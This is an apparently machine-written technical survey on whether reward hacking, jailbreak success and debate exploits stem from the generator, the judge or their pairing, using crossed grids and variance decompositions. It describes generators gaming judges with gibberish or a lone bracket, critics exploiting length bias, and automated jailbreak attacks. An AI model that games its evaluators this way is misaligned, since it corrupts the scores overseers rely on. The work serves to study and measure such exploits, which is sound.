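# Attributing evaluation exploits to the generator or the judge in paired model experiments

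## Why one generator–judge pair cannot show where an exploit came from

Developers of AI systems often use one language model to score the output of another. They may use the scores in training, to make high-scoring outputs more likely, or as the measurement in a safety test. Scoring models make mistakes, so some outputs score higher than they should. Paired model experiments are meant to show whether the cause is the model that wrote the output, the model that scored it, or something particular to the two together.

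*Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (Wang, 2026) gives a typical case. Randy drew 5 pictures, Peter drew 3 more than Randy, and Quincy drew 20 more than Peter, and the task was to find the total. At step 57 of a training run, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters correctly worked out that Peter drew 8 and Quincy 28, but then added 5, 8 and 28 and got 31 instead of 41. A model with 7 billion parameters, whose score was the only reward in that run, read the solution without access to the right answer, gave it 0.82 out of 1, and so accepted it.

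The small model is the *generator*, which produces the answer, argument or attack being scored. The larger model is the *judge*, though a set of automatic tests can also be the judge. The reference answer, 41, is the *gold label*, a trusted measure of correctness. Researchers use it only to audit the judge, which does not see it. A *false positive* is a wrong output that the judge accepts. It is also an *exploit* if the output was optimized for the judge's score, as it was in Wang's training run.

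That last distinction is hard to apply to a single answer. Small models make arithmetic mistakes even when no judge is involved. Before training began, this judge already accepted about 22% of the generator's wrong answers at a threshold that accepted 80% of the correct ones. The 31 may be something the generator learned, or it may be an ordinary mistake that the judge would have accepted before training.

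Exploits turn up in three fields that mostly work apart from one another.

*Reward hacking* is a problem in reinforcement learning, where a generator produces outputs, a judge scores them, and training makes high-scoring outputs more common. If the judge makes systematic errors, training can teach the generator to trigger them. The score then rises while the actual quality of the outputs stays flat or falls.

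*Jailbreaking* means getting a safety-trained model to help with a harmful request that it would normally refuse. Often another language model writes the attack prompt and revises it after each refusal.

*Debate* is a proposed way to supervise models whose work is hard to check. Two sides argue before a judge, usually a weaker model, in the hope that each will expose the other's errors. A debater wins by convincing the judge, so it also has an incentive to mislead.

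### Four quantities in one number

When a researcher trains one generator against one judge, the number of wrong answers the judge accepts depends first on how often the generator is wrong. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model on school maths problems, using the model's own approval as the reward and an answer format that suppressed reasoning. By the end of training, the judge passed 94% of the answers, of which only 20% were right. On a related set of problems where the model could write out its reasoning, 84% of its answers were correct before training, and the gap between pass rate and accuracy after training was only about 9 points. The judge still accepted 54% of the wrong answers, but there were far fewer of them.

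Errors also differ in how convincing they are. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, gave one judge, Qwen2.5-72B, wrong maths answers from several generators. It rejected 68% of those from Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those from the stronger Qwen3-32B. Weak generators tend to contradict themselves, while a strong one may miss a case early and then reason consistently from that mistake.

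Such a difference can come from the judge's leniency as well as the generator's persuasiveness. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) compares wrong answers from a 70-billion- and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model under 19 reward models, which are judges that output a number. With a fixed pass mark, the larger model's errors passed more often under 16 of the 19. When the researchers reset the mark so that 90% of each generator's *correct* answers passed, the larger model's errors passed more often under only 9 of the 19, as expected by chance. The judges probably gave higher marks to everything the larger model wrote, right or wrong. Whether to call that a convincing generator or a lenient judge depends on where one sets the pass mark.

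A judge's initial leniency is a poor guide to its *susceptibility*, the rise in its false-positive rate when generators are optimized or prompted to win its approval. In Zhou's experiments, the untrained 8-billion-parameter judge at first accepted 44% of its generator's wrong answers and the 4-billion-parameter judge 65%. After the generators were trained, the figures were 93% and 89%, so the judge that had been stricter became the more lenient one. Zhou froze both judges for this measurement, so the rise came from a change in the mix of errors they had to read. Susceptibility therefore depends on the generator and how it is trained. Because each judge faced a generator built from the same model as itself, the figures cannot show whether the larger judge was easier to persuade or the larger generator was more persuasive.

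A run with no exploit can be just as ambiguous. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, trained a 7-billion-parameter generator on maths problems with a judge that compared its answers with the reference. In one run the judge was an off-the-shelf model, and in another it was the same model after extra training in checking answers, which had made it more accurate. Around step 450 the generator began to fool the more accurate judge with a lone "{" or long stretches of gibberish. It never fooled the original judge this way, but when Huang and colleagues tried such tricks on that judge by hand, empty symbols fooled it about 24% of the time. They suspect that their generator was too weak to discover the exploit. If they are right, the run with the original judge does not show that this judge would be safe to use with a stronger generator.

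*Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026) paired the same two judges with identical starting generators, seeded with small doses of 14 known tricks. On hard problems, the generator exploited the more accurate judge in all three runs and the original in one of three, so the judges differ even with the starting generator held constant. But the generator's habits also mattered. In the 12 main runs where exploitation occurred, the first trick to take hold was always the one with the highest product of the generator's initial rate of producing it and the judge's rate of accepting it. Ranking tricks by the judge's acceptance rate alone identified this trick in 6 of the 12 runs, and ranking by the generator's initial rate alone did so in 2. Control runs without seeding showed no exploitation within 300 steps, even though they used the most vulnerable judge in the core set.

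### Three accounts of what drives exploitation

The oldest of the competing accounts attributes exploits mainly to the generator's ability. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, built four environments with flawed rewards and varied the agents' capacity and training time, among other things. More capable agents often scored higher on the flawed reward and lower on the true one, sometimes with an abrupt change past a certain level of ability. In *SpecBench* (2026), a newer study of coding agents, the gap between visible and hidden test scores instead shrank with ability. Strong and weak models alike did well on the visible tests, but stronger models did better on the hidden ones. Greater ability may help a generator find loopholes but also let it solve more tasks without them.

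On the *judge account*, the judge's accuracy determines how far exploitation goes, whatever the generator. The account is appealing because a generator can exploit only errors that the judge is disposed to make. However, the verifier that Huang and colleagues improved fits this account poorly, at least if accuracy means accuracy on ordinary answers, because those answers rarely test how a judge handles a single bracket.

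The *gap account* explains exploits by the *capability gap*, the difference in measured ability between the two models. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) write in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* that reward hacking "worsens precisely when the judge is weaker than the policy" (the policy is the generator). Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, model the chance that an overseer beats an adversary as a function of the difference between their scores. Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) argue in *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* that a jailbreak attacker loses its advantage once the target surpasses it in general ability.

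Wang tested the judge account against the gap account directly by training generators against frozen judges, which receive no updates during the run. Most of the other evidence comes from experiments that vary one side at a time. Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge and found that hacking sped up. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) describes the reverse experiment, with one type of judge fixed and generators of four sizes. When that judge reasoned before scoring, the 8-billion-parameter generator reached its peak quality around step 130 and then declined, while the 4-billion one peaked around step 320 and the two smallest near the end of the recorded period. Changing either model also changes the gap, so the gap account explains both results as well as the judge account explains the first and the generator's ability explains the second.

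### What a crossed grid adds

To illustrate the difficulty with invented numbers, suppose two generators have skills of 1 and 2 on a common scale, and two judges have skills of 2 and 3. The cells give the share of wrong answers that the judge might accept after training under each account.

| | Weaker judge (skill 2) | Stronger judge (skill 3) |
|---|---|---|
| **Weaker generator (skill 1)** | Generator's ability: 20%. Judge account: 60%. Gap account: 40% | 20% on every account |
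| **Stronger generator (skill 2)** | 60% on every account | Generator's ability: 60%. Judge account: 20%. Gap account: 40% |

A researcher who compares only the top-right pair with the bottom-left pair will see acceptance triple, from 20% to 60%. Every account predicts this increase, because the bottom-left pair has a stronger generator and a weaker judge, and its judge is no longer stronger than its generator. Since both models changed at once, the comparison cannot show which change mattered. Repeating it would only measure their combined effect more precisely.

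Holding one model fixed helps only partly. If we keep the stronger generator and replace the weaker judge with the stronger one, moving along the bottom row, the judge account predicts a fall from 60% to 20% and the gap account predicts a fall from 60% to 40%. Any fall counts against the view that only the generator matters, but it does not decide between the other two accounts, because nobody knows in advance how steep the fall should be under either. The result from Kenton and colleagues' weaker judge has this limitation. Comparisons down a column, which hold the judge fixed, can count against the judge account but cannot separate the effect of the generator's ability from that of the gap.

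The informative comparison is between the top-left and bottom-right cells, because the judge leads by 1 in both. Equal rates favour the gap account. A higher rate in the top-left cell favours the judge account, and a higher rate in the bottom-right cell favours the generator's ability. Two matched pairs chosen for their equal gap would be enough for this test. A *crossed grid*, which pairs every generator with every judge, also allows row and column comparisons, which can be used to check whether changing the judge has the same effect for both generators.

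Statisticians divide the variation in such a grid into three parts. The generator's *main effect* is the difference between generators, averaged over the judges, and the judge's main effect is the difference between judges, averaged over the generators. The *interaction* is the remaining variation, which belongs to particular pairs. If three cells were at 20% and only the stronger generator with the weaker judge reached 60%, there would be an interaction, because the stronger generator would have exploited a flaw in the weaker judge that the weaker generator did not exploit and the stronger judge did not have.

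The gap account includes no interaction, even though it seems to be about the pair. The gap is the judge's skill minus the generator's, and the account's four numbers in the table (40, 20, 60 and 40) consist only of two main effects of equal size. Finding 40% in both equal-gap cells would show that the two skills carry equal weight in opposite directions, but not that the pairing matters beyond what each model contributes.

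The grid also needs a common scale for skill, which is hard to define because solving a problem and checking a solution are different tasks. Engels and colleagues give each model a separate score for each role. In their debate game on TruthfulQA, a set of factual questions, judges' scores rose with general ability while debaters' scores stayed flat. A wider gap in general ability would therefore matter in that game if it came from a less capable judge, but not if it came from a more capable debater. Training complicates the comparison further because the runs in a row of the grid share only their *starting* generator. After a hundred steps against different judges, the copies of that generator are different models.

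### Who exploits whom in the three fields

The same roles appear in each field under different names.

| | Reward hacking | Jailbreaking | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Produces the optimized output** | Generator | Attacker | Two debaters, or a solver and a critic |
| **Makes the exploited error** | Judge | Target model | Judge |
| **Measures whether the exploit worked** | Gold label | Separate grader | Gold label |

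In jailbreak research, the exploited party is the target, and its error is to comply. Panfilov and colleagues tested more than 600 attacker–target pairs. During each attack, a copy of the attacker model scored the target's replies and fed the scores back to the attacker. Afterwards, a grader that had taken no part in the attack judged whether the target had given harmful help. This grader plays the same role as the gold label in a maths experiment, but it is also a model and has its own false-positive rate.

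This makes the attack success rate, the usual statistic, harder to interpret. *The Missing Compliance Class* (2026) describes it as the joint output of a pipeline that includes the grader and its instructions, although leaderboards present it as a property of the target. Changing the grader can reverse a ranking. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) cites an attack whose success rate was 24% against Claude Haiku and 40% against Claude 3.5 Sonnet with a rule-based grader, but 64% and 36% with ChatGPT as the grader.

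An attack can also exploit the grader by accident. Many evaluations count a success if the grader flags any one of a large number of attempts, so each attempt adds another chance of a false positive. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compares several attacks, including best-of-N, which relies on repeated sampling. Best-of-N looked like the strongest attack, but much of its apparent success came from the grader's false positives, and it was the weakest after a correction for them.

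In debate, the judge is still the exploited party, but it may face two generators. Kenton and colleagues train a single model both to write solutions and, as a critic, to argue that they are wrong. The critic receives whatever share of the reward the solver doesn't win, so it can also exploit the judge, by getting it to reject a correct answer. In early runs without a word limit, the critiques kept getting longer, and the critic won on almost every problem by exploiting the judge's bias towards length. A count of false positives would not have shown this exploit, because the judge's error was to reject too many solutions.

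Adding a critic gives even an ordinary false positive another possible source. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), which tested judges on a set of abstract grid puzzles called ARC, between 89% and 100% of false positives occurred because the judge adopted the solver's proposed rule and reran the solver's own examples, without checking the rule against the grid that the solver still had to fill in. Critics that endorsed a wrong solution had accepted the solver's framing in the same way in 85% to 100% of cases. Because the solver, critic and judge can all contribute to the same false positive, an experiment on debate has to vary the critic as well as the solver and the judge.

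## Formulas for dividing an exploit between generator and judge

Researchers who train a generator against a judge usually track the share of answers that the judge passes and the share that are correct by the gold label. The first share minus the second is a common measure of reward hacking. This difference rises when the judge passes an incorrect answer and falls when it fails a correct one, so the two kinds of mistake can offset each other.

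### What the gap contains

Call the share of correct answers that the judge rejects the false-negative rate (FNR). Every answer that passes is either a correct one that the judge accepts or a wrong one that it accepts, so

pass rate = accuracy × (1 − FNR) + (1 − accuracy) × FPR

Subtracting accuracy from both sides gives the identity that Zhou uses to analyse the gap:

pass rate − accuracy = (1 − accuracy) × FPR − accuracy × FNR

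This is bookkeeping, so it holds for any generator and any judge as long as the gold label is right.

Suppose a generator answers 60 of 100 questions correctly, and the judge accepts 30% of wrong answers and rejects 10% of correct ones. Then 12 of the 40 wrong answers pass and 6 of the 60 correct answers fail. The pass rate is 66%, only 6 points above accuracy, but almost a fifth of the passing answers are wrong. If the judge rejected 20% of correct answers, the pass rate would equal accuracy, and the same 12 wrong answers would still pass. An auditor therefore needs both error rates, not just the gap between pass rate and accuracy.

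The gap is largest when the judge accepts every wrong answer and rejects no correct one. FPR is then 1, FNR is 0, and the gap equals 1 − accuracy. A generator that is right 80% of the time cannot open a gap above 0.20, however gullible the judge. Zhou compared this ceiling with the gaps that appeared after training:

| Generator and task | Ceiling | Gap after training |
|---|---|---|
| 4B, school maths, reasoning suppressed | 0.79 | 0.74 |
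| 8B, school maths, reasoning suppressed | 0.68 | 0.62 |
| 4B, school maths, reasoning written out | 0.16 | 0.09 |
| 4B, factual questions (TruthfulQA) | 0.11 | −0.04 |

The gap is smaller in the third row than in the first partly because there were fewer wrong answers and partly because the judge accepted a smaller share of them (54%, against 91% in the first row). The gap in the last row is negative because the judge wrongly rejected more answers than it wrongly accepted.

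Zhou computes the ceiling from accuracy before training. That works when training doesn't change accuracy, as in Zhou's runs, but it can fail otherwise. One of Wang's generators initially solved 33% of held-out problems, which gives a ceiling of 0.67. After 150 steps of training against the weakest Qwen2.5 judge, its accuracy had fallen to 9% and the judge accepted nearly everything, so the gap was about 0.91. The identity still holds because the ceiling rose as accuracy fell, but a forecast based on starting accuracy would have been too low.

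The final gap includes errors that existed before any optimization. Zhou's 4B model began with a pass rate of 72% and an accuracy of 21%, so ordinary false positives made up about 0.51 of the final gap of 0.74, and training added the other 0.23. Accuracy barely changed, and the judge rejected about 4% of correct answers both before and after training, so nearly all of the increase came from a higher FPR.

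The FPR depends on the generator as well as the judge, since the same judge accepts a larger share of some generators' errors than of others', so the identity does not divide the blame into a generator's part (1 − accuracy) and a judge's part (FPR). In Wang's data, the FPR differed between generators even before training. When the pass mark was set to accept 80% of each generator's correct answers, all four judges tested with both generators accepted wrong answers from the 1.5B generator more often than those from the 0.5B generator.

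Zhou derives a different limit for a judge that first solves the problem without using the submitted answer and accepts only an exact match. Such a judge can accept a wrong answer only if it has made the same mistake, so its FPR cannot exceed its error rate on the problems that the generator gets wrong. The generator's wording no longer affects the FPR, but its mistakes still do, since it may fail on exactly the problems that the judge finds hard. In Zhou's maths experiment this limit was about 0.07. A judge that was told to recompute the answer but could see the submitted one still accepted 72% of wrong answers, so it cannot have been solving the problems independently.

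### Splitting a grid into main effects and interaction

Dividing the FPR itself takes a crossed grid, for which the standard model is

outcome = overall mean + generator effect + judge effect + interaction + noise

A generator's main effect is its row mean minus the overall mean, and a judge's main effect is its column mean minus the overall mean. Noise is chance variation between runs.

Wang provides a suitable grid from training two generators against four frozen judges. Each entry is a *fooled fraction*, the rise in FPR since the start of training divided by the largest possible rise. For the smaller generator and the 7B judge, the FPR rose from 16% to 47%, which is 31 points out of a possible 84, or about 0.37. The table gives the average over steps 101 to 150, by which point the early rise was over in most pairs.

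| Generator | Qwen-1.5B judge | Qwen-3B judge | Qwen-7B judge | Llama-3B judge | Row mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **0.5B** | 0.975 | 0.816 | 0.374 | 0.834 | 0.750 |
| **1.5B** | 0.965 | 0.654 | 0.414 | 0.802 | 0.709 |
| **Column mean** | 0.970 | 0.735 | 0.394 | 0.818 | 0.729 |

Wang did not publish a decomposition of these values. The one that follows is a new calculation.

The total variation, which is the sum of the eight entries' squared distances from the overall mean of 0.729, is 0.3710. The row means lie 0.0205 above and below the overall mean. The generators' part of the variation is the square of that distance, counted once for each of the eight entries, or 8 × 0.0205² = 0.0034.

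The column means differ from the overall mean by +0.241, +0.006, −0.335 and +0.089. The squares of these differences sum to 0.1783, and each column has two entries, so the judges' part is 0.3565.

The remaining 0.0111 comes from entries that the two main effects fail to predict. For the 0.5B generator with the Qwen-3B judge, for instance, they predict 0.729 + 0.021 + 0.006, or about 0.756, but the actual value is 0.816.

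The generator accounts for 0.9% of the total, the judge for 96.1%, and interaction plus noise for 3.0%. By this measure, the depth of exploitation depended overwhelmingly on the judge, which supports the judge account for depth. The table has no data on speed.

Squaring exaggerates the contrast. The column means span 0.576 and the row means differ by 0.041, a ratio of about 14 to 1, while the ratio of the two sums of squares is over 100 to 1. The judges also had more room to differ, because they come from two model families and vary almost fivefold in size, whereas the two generators come from the same family and differ threefold.

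### Shares depend on the models in the grid

If we repeat the calculation without the Qwen-7B judge, the judge's share falls to 81%, and the shares for the generator and for interaction plus noise each rise to about 10%.

The remaining six entries have not changed. The difference between the row means grows from 0.041 to 0.068, because the 7B judge was the only one that the larger generator fooled more than the smaller one did. But the shares change mainly because the total variation shrinks from 0.371 to 0.070. That judge was unusually resistant and accounted for most of the differences between judges, so without it the other sources of variation make up a larger share of the total. Adding a much stronger generator could shift the shares just as far in the other direction.

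The 96% figure describes only these two generators and four judges, so it doesn't show that judges account for 96% of exploitation in general. To generalize, statisticians treat the models in a grid as a sample and estimate how much variance each factor contributes in the wider population. For the generators here, the usual estimate is slightly below zero, which by convention counts as zero. With only two generators, that is weak evidence that generators in general make no difference.

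### Credit depends on which model changes first

A different problem is how to divide a change in the fooled fraction between the generator and the judge when two pairs differ in both. For example, the fraction rises by 0.280, from 0.374 for the 0.5B generator with the 7B judge to 0.654 for the 1.5B generator with the Qwen-3B judge.

One way to divide the change between the generator and the judge is to replace them one at a time. Replacing the generator first raises the value from 0.374 to 0.414, and replacing the judge then raises it to 0.654. If the judge is replaced first, the value rises to 0.816, and replacing the generator then lowers it to 0.654.

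| Order of replacement | Credit to generator | Credit to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Generator first | +0.040 | +0.240 |
| Judge first | −0.162 | +0.442 |
| Average of both orders | −0.061 | +0.341 |

The larger generator thus appears to increase exploitation slightly or reduce it considerably, depending on the order. The two estimates differ by 0.202, which is the interaction between these four entries. If the generators had differed by the same amount under both judges, the order would not have mattered.

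The bottom row is the *Shapley split*, named after the mathematician Lloyd Shapley. It averages each factor's contribution over all possible orders of changing the factors, which gives each factor half of the interaction when there are two. The credits always add up to the full change, and all orders count equally. But the even split is a convention, because the data don't show that each model caused half of the effect that occurred only in combination. A debate experiment with a solver, a critic and a judge would have six orders to average.

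For a practical decision, one of the two orders is often more useful than the average. A developer who already has the smaller generator and the 7B judge, and is considering the cheaper Qwen-3B judge, should expect the fooled fraction to rise by 0.442. The Shapley figure of 0.341 would understate this increase because it averages in the effect of switching judges with a generator the developer does not have.

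The +0.040 also depends on a labelling error. Wang read 50 answers from the 1.5B generator that the 7B judge had accepted and the gold label had marked wrong, and 12 of them were correct. The script behind the gold label took the last number in the text, so when a solution ended with "240 oysters in 2 hours" it recorded the answer as 2. With a better script, the fooled fraction for that pair is 0.367 instead of 0.414, and the generator's contribution in the first order disappears. A small labelling error can thus reverse the sign of a comparison between two cells, but it hardly changes the shares for the whole grid, which remain about 1% for the generator, 97% for the judge and 2% for the rest.

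### Interaction depends on the scale

All of these calculations treat a rise from 50% to 60% as equal to a rise from 85% to 95%. An alternative is to use the *logit*, the natural logarithm of the odds, ln(p / (1 − p)). On that scale, a rise from 50% to 73% and a rise from 95% to 98% each add about 1. Rating systems for games generally use this scale or a similar one.

The choice affects what counts as an interaction. The next table gives the 0.5B generator's fooled fraction minus the 1.5B generator's, under each judge.

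| | Qwen-1.5B judge | Qwen-3B judge | Qwen-7B judge | Llama-3B judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Difference in fractions** | +0.010 | +0.162 | −0.040 | +0.032 |
| **Difference in logits** | +0.35 | +0.85 | −0.17 | +0.22 |

The generator matters about three times as much under the Llama judge as under Qwen-1.5B when effects are measured in fractions. In logits, it matters more under Qwen-1.5B, because a one-point difference near the top of the scale is a large change in the odds. Switching from fractions to logits also lowers the share of interaction plus noise in the whole grid from 3.0% to 1.6%.

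The logit figures also magnify noise when the fooled fraction is near 0 or 1. The two Qwen-1.5B entries average only two training runs each, so chance could easily produce a difference of 0.010. Logits are undefined at 0 and 1, and also for negative fractions, which can occur if the judge ends up accepting fewer wrong answers than at the start.

The choice of scale can matter far more than it does here. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026), three judges labeled 141 model responses as safe or unsafe. About 94% of the labels were "safe", and the judges disagreed about a few borderline responses. The interaction between response and judge made up 44% of the variance on the probability scale and 87% on the logit scale. The variance components ranked in the same order on both scales, but neither percentage would carry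 over to a benchmark with a different share of unsafe responses.

Probabilities are the natural choice for estimating how many wrong answers will earn a reward. Logits are better suited to a theory in which the two models' skills add up on the logit scale. The gap account is usually such a theory, and Wang, for example, measures the capability gap as a difference between logits. The account predicts no interaction only on the scale where the skills add up, so an interaction in raw acceptance rates does not by itself refute it.

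### Adding items and repeated runs

Each number in the grid is an average over the problems that the generator attempted, so a difference in problems can look like a difference between generators. The FPR covers only wrong answers, and a stronger generator gets fewer problems wrong and probably different ones. Wang checked for this by recalculating the fooled fractions on 324 problems that both generators had got wrong in every sample before training. With Qwen-3B as the judge, the fraction was 0.83 for the smaller generator and 0.66 for the larger one. With Qwen-7B, it was 0.37 for the smaller and 0.34 for the larger. These are close to the values for all problems, so the choice of problems does not explain the pattern in the grid.

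*Generalizability theory* handles such questions more systematically. It studies how each source of variation limits the reliability of a score, and it comes from educational testing, where a student's mark depends on the student, the questions and the examiner. Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, applies it to 350,000 scores that language models gave to other models' answers. A "system" in this work is a generator with a particular prompt, and an "item" is a question. The full model is

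score = mean + system + item + judge + (system × item) + (system × judge) + (item × judge) + (system × item × judge) + rerun noise

The system × item term covers questions that suit one generator better than another. The item × judge term covers questions on which a judge is unusually strict or lenient with every generator. The system × judge term is the generator–judge interaction, averaged over questions.

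The last two terms cannot be told apart if each judge scores each answer only once. Suppose the other terms predict a score of 3 and the judge gives a 4. The extra point may be a stable reaction to that answer, which would recur on every run, or it may be chance. Distinguishing the two requires at least a second run, so Anand collected three runs per combination.

Repeated calls measure a judge's noise only if the judge generates a new response each time. At first, 99.8% of Anand's repeated calls returned an identical response because the service that passed requests to the models was reusing saved answers. The measured noise was therefore zero, and the judges looked perfectly consistent.

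The 3% left over in Wang's grid has the same problem, because one average per pair doesn't show how much of it is interaction. The runs behind those averages could vary a good deal. In four runs of the 1.5B generator against the 7B judge that differed only in random seed, the fooled fraction reached one half at steps 51, 88 and 90 in three runs, and did not reach it within 150 steps in the fourth.

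Once a researcher has estimated the separate variances, generalizability theory predicts how reliable a different design would be. For a comparison between systems, the error variance is

σ²(system × item) / items + σ²(system × judge) / judges + σ²(system × item × judge) / (items × judges) + σ²(noise) / (items × judges × runs)

where σ² stands for variance. Reliability is the variance between systems divided by the sum of that variance and the error variance.

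Adding items shrinks every term except the second, so reliability with a single judge levels off at σ²(system) / (σ²(system) + σ²(system × judge)). On MT-Bench, a set of 80 conversational questions, Anand put this limit at 0.60 for a panel of nine judges, which implies that the interaction variance is two-thirds of the variance between systems. By the same formula, averaging two judges would raise the limit to 0.75, and averaging three would raise it to 0.82.

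These figures depend on which models are included, as do the shares in Wang's grid. Anand's nine judges included an outdated model and a deliberately weak one. With only the six current models, the limit on MT-Bench rose from 0.60 to 0.80. Differences between systems made up 4.5% of the variance across all 42 systems, but 2.8% among ten current frontier models, which are more alike.

How judges are asked to evaluate answers matters even more. When they chose the better of two answers instead of scoring each one, the limit rose to 0.99, though that experiment had only 11 systems and did not use MT-Bench's own procedure. Judges who disagree about what deserves a 4 may still agree about which answer is better. But answer order biased these comparisons, and a system won 8.6 percentage points more often when its answer came first.

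The formula omits the judge's main effect because a lenient judge raises the scores of both systems in a comparison and leaves the difference between them unchanged. This makes sense for a leaderboard, since a judge that every generator fools equally would not change the ranking. But for the study of exploits, it removes nearly everything of interest, because the judge's main effect accounted for 96% of the variation in Wang's grid.

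### Judge offsets and what averaging removes

The judge's main effect returns when the question is how high one generator's score should be. Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues (2026), in *CyclicJudge*, give each judge a fixed offset, its distance from the average of the whole panel. If a benchmark has n questions, m answers per question and K judges drawn at random from a panel of T, the variance of its average score is

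σ²(question) / n + σ²(answer) / (n × m) + σ²(residual) / (n × m × K) + (σ²(judge) / K) × (T − K) / (T − 1)

The last term is the only one that doesn't depend on the number of questions or answers. It shrinks as K grows and is zero when the whole panel takes part. For the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on MT-Bench, with one answer per question and one judge, the judge term is 0.947 and the other three together are 0.041, so collecting more questions would barely help.

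Running every judge on every answer takes many judge calls, so the paper proposes rotating the judges. The first judge scores the first answer, the second judge scores the second, and so on around the panel. Each judge appears equally often and the judges' offsets cancel, and each answer needs only one judge call.

Zhu and colleagues compared the options on MT-Bench, using five models as both generators and judges, with a budget of five judge calls per question. A single judge's top model differed from the full panel's choice in 51% of simulated benchmarks. Picking a judge at random for each answer cut this to 33%, using all five judges on one answer cut it to 27%, and rotation cut it to 20%. With a single judge, the rate stayed near 50% even when the budget increased.

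The paper fits its model separately for each generator, so a judge's offset combines its general leniency with its treatment of that generator. GPT-5.2 scored Qwen's answers 1.04 points below the panel average on a ten-point scale, but its own answers only about 0.05 points below. A two-way model would assign part of that difference to the interaction between judge and generator. Other interactions, such as a judge's strictness on certain questions, go into the residual.

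The formula also assumes that the offset stays constant, which is reasonable for a benchmark, but training against a judge pushes its offset up. Rotating judges would still dilute an exploit that worked on only one judge out of five, because four-fifths of the scores would come from the others, but it wouldn't help against an exploit that worked on all five. In the model, any bias that the whole panel shares becomes part of the generator's own average, where it looks like quality.

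Messing's broader framework, *Total Evaluation Error*, adds the wording of the judge's instructions and the sampling temperature (which sets how random a model's output is) as sources of variance. It uses a pilot study to estimate the variance from each source and predict which design change would reduce the error most. In the safety study, disagreement between judges about particular responses accounted for far more of the variance than the wording of the instructions, which accounted for about 4%. Using one judge instead of three would have roughly doubled the variance of the final estimate.

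The framework covers one layer at a time, either the models under test or the judges. Messing states that it leaves out interactions between the two layers, which an attribution study needs. In the safety study, four models answered the same 36 prompts, and the analysis treated each response as a separate item. If one judge was lenient towards one model, the leniency would show up as disagreement about individual responses. The researcher knows which model wrote each response, so this disagreement could be split further by model, but the published analysis does not do this.

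### Variance in scores is not variance in exploitation

Much of this theory divides up scores, and a score can be high because the answer is good rather than because of an exploit. The MT-Bench averages published by Zhu and colleagues form a grid of five generators and five judges. In a two-way decomposition of these averages, again a new calculation, the generator accounts for 43% of the variation, the judge for 35%, and interaction plus noise for 22%. The published confidence intervals suggest that little of that 22% is noise.

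Most of this 43% may reflect that some of the models write better answers, so comparing it with the generator's 1% in Wang's grid doesn't show that generators matter more on MT-Bench. Without a gold label, nobody can separate the points an answer earned from those it gained through a judge's error.

The 22% also needs careful interpretation. As a judge, Qwen gave all five models averages between 7.87 and 8.02, while GPT-5.2 gave them averages between 6.09 and 8.67. A judge that hardly distinguishes between models will overrate the weakest one, which on this benchmark was Qwen itself. Zhu and colleagues note that Qwen's high marks for its own answers are consistent with a preference for its own work, but they are equally consistent with Qwen scoring every model about the same. The Llama judge also gave Qwen higher scores than the two main effects predict.

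Reliability statistics can mislead in a similar way. In *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, Zhu (2026) asked Claude Haiku 4.5 to check short science answers against lists of ten points. A standard coefficient of internal consistency, which measures how strongly the verdicts on the ten points correlate, was 0.522 for the judge's verdicts and 0.523 for the gold labels. A judge that made no mistakes would have received almost the same value, so 0.52 can't be taken as the judge's reliability.

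In simulations that held the judge's error rate at 4.7%, Zhu could move the coefficient from 0.01 to 0.68 by changing only how much the answers differed in quality. The coefficient is a ratio of variances, so it changes whenever the range of cases does. The judge's share fell for the same reason after we dropped the 7B judge. Learning about the judge itself requires either gold labels or a design that varies the judge or its instructions.

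Choi, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, take the second route. They show each judge the same samples under slightly different instructions, for example with typing errors or synonyms. On the logit scale, their model gives each sample one underlying quality and each version of the instructions its own strictness and sensitivity. This separates the effect of the wording from differences between samples. But "quality" here means whatever the judge rewards consistently, so a consistent preference for confident mistakes would be counted as quality. Choi and colleagues interpret a reliability below 0.7 as a sign that a model is unfit to judge. Zhu objects that this figure, too, depends on how varied the samples are.

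A developer can still exploit variance in scores by choosing a favourable judge afterwards, without training a generator to fool anyone. Messing considers a developer who tries K versions of an evaluation, with different judges or prompts, and publishes the best result. If the versions' scores differ only by random variation, the expected inflation is the standard deviation of those scores multiplied by the expected maximum of K draws from a standard normal distribution, which is about 1.5 for ten versions. In a simulation based on a five-point scale, the developer gained 0.26 points this way without improving the model, and differences between judges accounted for 73% of the variance that made the gain possible. Averaging three judges cut the gain by 30%.

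Even a study with gold labels has to choose which quantity to decompose. In Wang's experiment, the generator accounts for 10% of the variation in FPR before training across the same eight pairs, the judge for 90%, and the rest is less than 1%. The larger generator's wrong answers passed more often, by about 9 percentage points on average. For the fooled fraction after training, the generator's share is 1%, and the smaller generator's average is slightly higher. Both results can be right, because the first concerns mistakes that nobody had optimized and the second concerns how much training added. A study that reported only the final FPR would combine the two effects.

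None of these decompositions explains the overall mean, because they divide only the differences between pairs. In Wang's grid that mean is 0.729, and even the most resistant judge reached about 0.4. If both generators had fooled all four judges equally, there would have been no variance to divide, but exploitation would have been just as serious. Finding the cause of the overall mean requires a control run with a different reward. Zhou ran one with the same training method and data but rewarded exact matches with the reference answer, and the judge's pass rate no longer diverged from accuracy.

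## Solver–verifier grids without training

Every cell of Wang's grid required training runs, so it has only eight cells. Filling a grid without further training takes much less compute, because each generator solves a set of problems once and every judge can then mark the same answers. In 2025 two groups built such grids, one with 15 models and the other with 37. Both groups call the judge a verifier and used problems with known solutions, which they did not show to the judges.

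### Ability and difficulty

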